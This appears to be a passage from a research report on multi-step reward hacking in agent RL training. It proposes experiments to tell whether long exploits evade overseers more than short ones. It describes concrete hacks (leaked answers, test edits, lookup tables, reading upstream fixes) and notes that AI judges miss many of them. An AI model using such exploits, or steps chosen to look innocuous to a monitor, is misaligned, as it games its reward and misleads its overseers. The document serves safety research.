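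GPT-5.2 was the best judge when shown one session at a time, as in *SWE-Marathon*'s audit, but it scored only 45 percent. Its score rose to 63 percent when it saw several sessions together. These are F1 scores, which penalise both missed hacks and false alarms, averaged over the hacked and honest sessions. A coin toss would score about 50 percent on an evenly divided set, so judging these sessions one at a time was close to useless. Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm but missed most of the hacks, and its score rose by 34 points when it saw ten sessions at once.

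Deshpande and colleagues looked at what the judges had missed. Often the user had accepted the result, and the judge took this as proof that nothing was wrong. Judges also excused agents that openly admitted to a shortcut. In other cases, the judges noticed poor code but attributed it to bad engineering.

The judges were fairly good at identifying changes to tests, which leave visible traces in the code. They were much worse at identifying hacks that required them to understand the purpose of the work, such as the use of leaked information. The human reviewers did well on both. This suggests that what a hack exploits can make it hard to recognise, even if it doesn't involve many steps. But the benchmark doesn't compare single-step with multi-step hacks, so it can't show whether needing several steps makes a hack even harder to recognise.

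Comparing runs is practical during training because Group Relative Policy Optimization already produces several runs of each task. But the judges did better when more of the runs in a group were honest. Once training has spread a hack to most runs, a judge has few honest ones left for comparison. Developers could address this by adding runs from an earlier copy of the model, if they had saved one from before the hack began.

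## What evidence would separate the two positions

In published experiments, an exploit that takes more steps is usually also harder to find or part of a longer task, so we can't tell which difference affected the result. This report proposes four tests that could separate these factors, and researchers have already run parts of each.

### The same loophole in one step or eight

The most direct test would offer an agent the same loophole in four versions. Suppose someone has left the answer to a coding task on the agent's machine. In the one-step version, a single command submits the leaked answer. In the others, the agent needs two, four or eight commands that work only when run in order. Every episode would last the same number of turns, and the exploit would always earn the same reward. Researchers would train copies of one model on each version, then measure how often the copies find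 the exploit during training and how often the same overseer catches it.

An agent will stumble on a long exploit less often than a short one, even if the long one is no more dangerous. Suppose it takes each necessary step half the time and makes 256 attempts:

| Dependent steps | Chance of completing the exploit | Expected completions in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 128 |
| 2 | 25% | 64 |
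| 4 | 6.25% | 16 |
| 8 | 0.39% | 1 |

How often a model produces an exploit before training helps predict which exploit it will learn first. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) showed this for exploits that fit in a single response. The researchers trained a small language model on maths problems, with an AI judge's verdict as the only reward. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone curly bracket. For each kind of worthless answer, the researchers calculated its "exposure" by multiplying how often the model gave it before training by how often the judge accepted it. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 it began with the exploit that had the highest exposure. The exploit that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

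A fair comparison therefore requires a model that completes all four versions about equally often before training begins. Researchers could arrange this by fine-tuning the model on a few examples of each exploit. Lyu and colleagues had to do something similar, because their original model gave worthless answers of these kinds only 19 times in 174,760 responses.

If the ordinary-gaming view is right, training should strengthen the eight-step exploit about as readily as the one-step exploit from an equal start, and the overseer should catch both about equally often. If the distinct-risk view is right, the overseer should miss the eight-step exploit more often, because each command looks ordinary. A steep fall in the catch rate as the number of steps increases would count against the ordinary-gaming view, and a level catch rate would count against the distinct-risk view.

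Roth et al. and Farquhar et al. both found that agents used longer exploits less often, but neither group measured whether an overseer would also catch those exploits less often.

A small research group could run this test, since Lyu and colleagues' whole study took about 242 GPU hours. Getting a model to hack at all may be harder. *Investigating reward hacking*, a post by the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit. These range from trivial ones, such as adding a particular comment to the code, to harder ones, such as altering the inputs that the verifier uses to work out the right answers. The group tried single-turn and multi-turn RL on Qwen 3 models, which learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

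The choice of model may help separate the two positions. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When not asked to hack, GPT-OSS 20B did so in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen 3 32B in under 5 percent.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a model uses one version of an exploit in 1 percent of runs and another in 3 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need this many runs of each version:

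$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[\,0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.03 \times 0.97\,\right]}{(0.03-0.01)^2} \approx 765$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of success. The term in square brackets measures how much the two rates vary by chance.

Lyu and colleagues' main training runs averaged 4.8 GPU hours. If each of the 765 runs per version is a separate training run of that size, one version would take about 3,700 GPU hours and four would take nearly 15,000. But planted exploits can produce much larger differences than 1 percent against 3 percent. If training found one version in 20 percent of runs and another in 60 percent, about 20 runs of each would be enough. Measuring the overseer's catch rate takes even less compute, because one training run produces many records to judge.

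The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. In *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model, an audit of 4,352 trajectories confirmed four hacks, all from repeated attempts at the same task. Counting these as four separate discoveries would overstate the evidence. If researchers ran each task ten times and the results within a task had a correlation of 0.1, they would need 1.9 times as many runs, or about 1,450 of each version.

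### Patching until only some exploits are left

Researchers could also patch an environment repeatedly and see which exploits last. In each round, they would train a fresh copy of the same model, list the exploits it found and patch them all. They would sort the exploits by how many steps each one needs, which they could check by rerunning it with one step removed at a time.

On the distinct-risk view, short exploits should run out first while long ones keep appearing, so long exploits should make up a larger share of what remains after each round. On the ordinary-gaming view, both should become rarer at about the same pace. Either result would be evidence against the other view.

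Long exploits might outlast short ones only because models attempt them less often. Lyu and colleagues found that halving exposure to an exploit roughly doubled the time before it took hold. A useful test would therefore compare long and short exploits that the original model completed at the same low rate.

New exploits also keep appearing when every exploit takes one step, so a steady supply of them isn't by itself evidence for the distinct-risk view. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the exploit that had come first in two of their runs, a different one took hold only 10 training steps later than the original had in one run and 20 training steps later in the other.

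In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score well under simulated rules, some based on real regulations. After every round, they added patches for the loopholes it had exploited. Over 100 rounds in five environments, the best scores mostly came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating to the end. Liu and colleagues think the loopholes kept appearing because many patches addressed the wording of an exploit but not how it worked.

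Their model wrote each plan in a single response. One plan for saving money on flights was to buy tickets that are cheaper because they continue past the traveller's real destination, use carry-on luggage so the traveller can leave early, and keep the bookings separate from frequent-flyer accounts. A traveller would need several steps to carry this out, but the model took only one, because the environment gave no response until the plan was complete. Anyone running this test would have to decide whether to count the traveller's steps or the model's.

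Researchers should also record how much reward each new exploit gets, because counting exploits alone can make repairs look ineffective. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a system that attacks and repairs the rubrics used to score answers. Over successive rewrites, the average lead of an exploit over an honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01, even though the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases after the first repair.

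*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (2026) reports that hacking became less successful in each of three rounds of patching on four benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues ran more rounds but did not sort the exploits by number of steps, and they left using their method during RL for future work.

The closest work in multi-turn RL is *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), in which Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to act as a clinical counsellor. Their reward model predicts which replies psychologists would prefer. In single-turn training, the counsellor wrote one reply to an existing conversation. In multi-turn training, it wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and every reply received credit for the average score. In both settings, the reward kept rising after scores on an independent benchmark of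 counselling quality had begun to fall.

Some exploits, such as stacking several questions in one reply, appeared in both kinds of training. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra comparisons that targeted the exploits from single-turn training. When they trained the counsellor again, hacking returned, mostly with different exploits.

This gives some support to the ordinary-gaming view, because stacked questions can raise the score of a single reply without any preparation. But the researchers' judge checked each reply against a list of bad habits, so it could easily have missed a plan that earned reward only across several replies. A university group could run a similar experiment with a smaller open model, although sorting the exploits would take a lot of careful work.

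### A shorter horizon after hardening

If the distinct-risk view is right, changing how training assigns credit should remove exploits that hardening missed. To test this, researchers would harden an environment until their attackers found nothing new, then train a current model on it. Some training runs would pass reward back over the whole episode, some over ten turns, and some would use MONA. All runs would receive the same approval from the same overseer. The researchers would then look for remaining exploits with a hidden check not used in training.

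The comparison should also include a group that trains on the whole episode after one more round of hardening that takes about the same resources as MONA. The distinct-risk view predicts that MONA will remove exploits that the extra hardening doesn't. The ordinary-gaming view predicts that few exploits will be left, and that the extra hardening will remove them at least as well as MONA does. If the remaining exploits were just as common with a short horizon, this would count against the distinct-risk view. The ordinary-gaming view would be less plausible if MONA removed previously unidentified exploits that further hardening had failed to stop.

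An agent may avoid hacking just because it can't do the task, which may explain Heath's best run with learned approval. Researchers should therefore compare versions of the agents that complete the task honestly at similar rates.

They also need to shorten the horizon enough. *ProCredit* (2026) describes a method for assigning credit to individual turns. With a discount rate of 0.95, each extra turn reduces the credit of earlier turns by 5 percent, so a move that sets up a hack 20 turns in advance would still get $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ of the credit. The method also includes an undiscounted score for the whole run, which reaches early turns in full. Ignoring all reward beyond ten turns would be a cleaner test than lowering the discount rate slightly.

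Zeng and colleagues plan to release their hardened tasks, some of which strong models could still exploit. An outside group could use them to run this test on an open model, but only the companies that train the strongest models can run it on those models.

### What the training logs contain

Developers could use records they may already have to find out how many hacks in real training are multi-step. Auditors would randomly sample trajectories from a training run, identify the hacks, and rerun each one with different steps removed to see whether at least two steps were jointly necessary.

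The distinct-risk view predicts that multi-step hacks will make up a substantial share of reward hacks, and that this share will rise as tasks lengthen and models improve. A share that stayed small would count against this view. The ordinary-gaming view predicts that most hacks will be short and familiar, so a large and growing share of multi-step hacks would count against it, especially if they went unnoticed for longer than single-step hacks.

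The share could be large, though, merely because it includes hacks that a reviewer could recognise from a single step. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an agent that had to repair a piece of software. The agent installed a newer release and read its source code to find the published fix. Like the copied code in *Maco-RL*, this arguably counts as a multi-step hack, but a reviewer would probably recognise the trick from the installation command. The distinct-risk view is mostly about hacks in which a reviewer would accept every step if shown it alone, so auditors should report the number of those separately.

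A large developer would have enough data to estimate what share of hacks are multi-step. In *MiMo-V2.6*, each batch contained about 25,000 trajectories, and confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent throughout training. One batch could therefore contain up to 500 confirmed hacks, and 400 would be enough to estimate the share to within about 5 percentage points. But the grader confirmed a hack when it found that the agent had relied on an external or leaked answer, so the total might omit other kinds of hacks.

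In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine agents in 147 environments, on episodes that could last over five hours. The hacks they list include using leaked reference answers, recovering solutions from the environment, and submitting lookup tables or constant answers. These are familiar exploits, even though the episodes were long and several agents worked together. The list doesn't show how many steps each hack required.

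The answer also depends on what auditors count as a hack. In Rajan's audit of 49 programming problems, 16.3 percent had an exploit if the count included only solutions that a reader had labelled as hacks. The share was 8.2 percent if those solutions also had to fail on inputs mentioned in the task. Auditors should set such rules before they see the results.

Developers also need good records. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from RL training, recommends saving every episode's full trajectory, each component of the reward and the version of the reward code. For this audit, developers would also have to save copies of the environment from which they could restart a run.

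Few people outside the large laboratories can see such logs. However, Golechha, Black and Bloom publicly released code, model checkpoints and rollouts from their work at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Researchers could use these to develop the method, but not to measure how common multi-step hacks are in a commercial training run.

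### Counting the hacks nobody caught

The main obstacle to all four tests is that researchers must count hacks the overseer missed. Suppose one-step and multi-step hacks each occur in 3 percent of runs, and the overseer catches 90 percent of the one-step hacks but only 30 percent of the multi-step ones. The logged rates would be 2.7 and 0.9 percent. Multi-step hacks would look a third as common, which would seem to support the ordinary-gaming view, even though they were just as common and much harder to catch.

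Checking a few unflagged runs by hand won't solve this. Thaman checked 50 and found no missed hacks, but the true rate could still be nearly 6 percent, about twice the higher rate in the sample-size example. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.5 percent of unflagged runs contain a hack, someone who can reliably recognise hacks would have to read about 600 runs and find none.

Planted exploits help because software can record when an agent uses one, whether or not the overseer notices. If the overseer catches 30 percent of planted multi-step exploits, researchers can divide the 0.9 percent rate detected in the logs by 0.3 to estimate a true rate of 3 percent. This assumes that the overseer is equally good at catching exploits nobody planted, which is doubtful because designers can plant only exploits they can think of.

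A held-out check, such as the hidden tests in *SpecBench*, doesn't require anyone to know about the exploit, but it also picks up honest mistakes. EleutherAI measured hacking as the difference between scores from a secure verifier and an exploitable verifier, and found that many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the exploitable verifier had missed. A held-out check also misses harm it doesn't measure, such as damage to another system.

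In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) offer a way to look for exploits that nobody planted. They automatically rewrote a model's instructions to increase its reward, leaving its weights unchanged. The resulting instructions described the exploits in easily readable language. Developers could do this before each round of hardening and patch whatever exploits they found. However, ordinary training might still find exploits that this method misses, especially ones that are hard to put into words.
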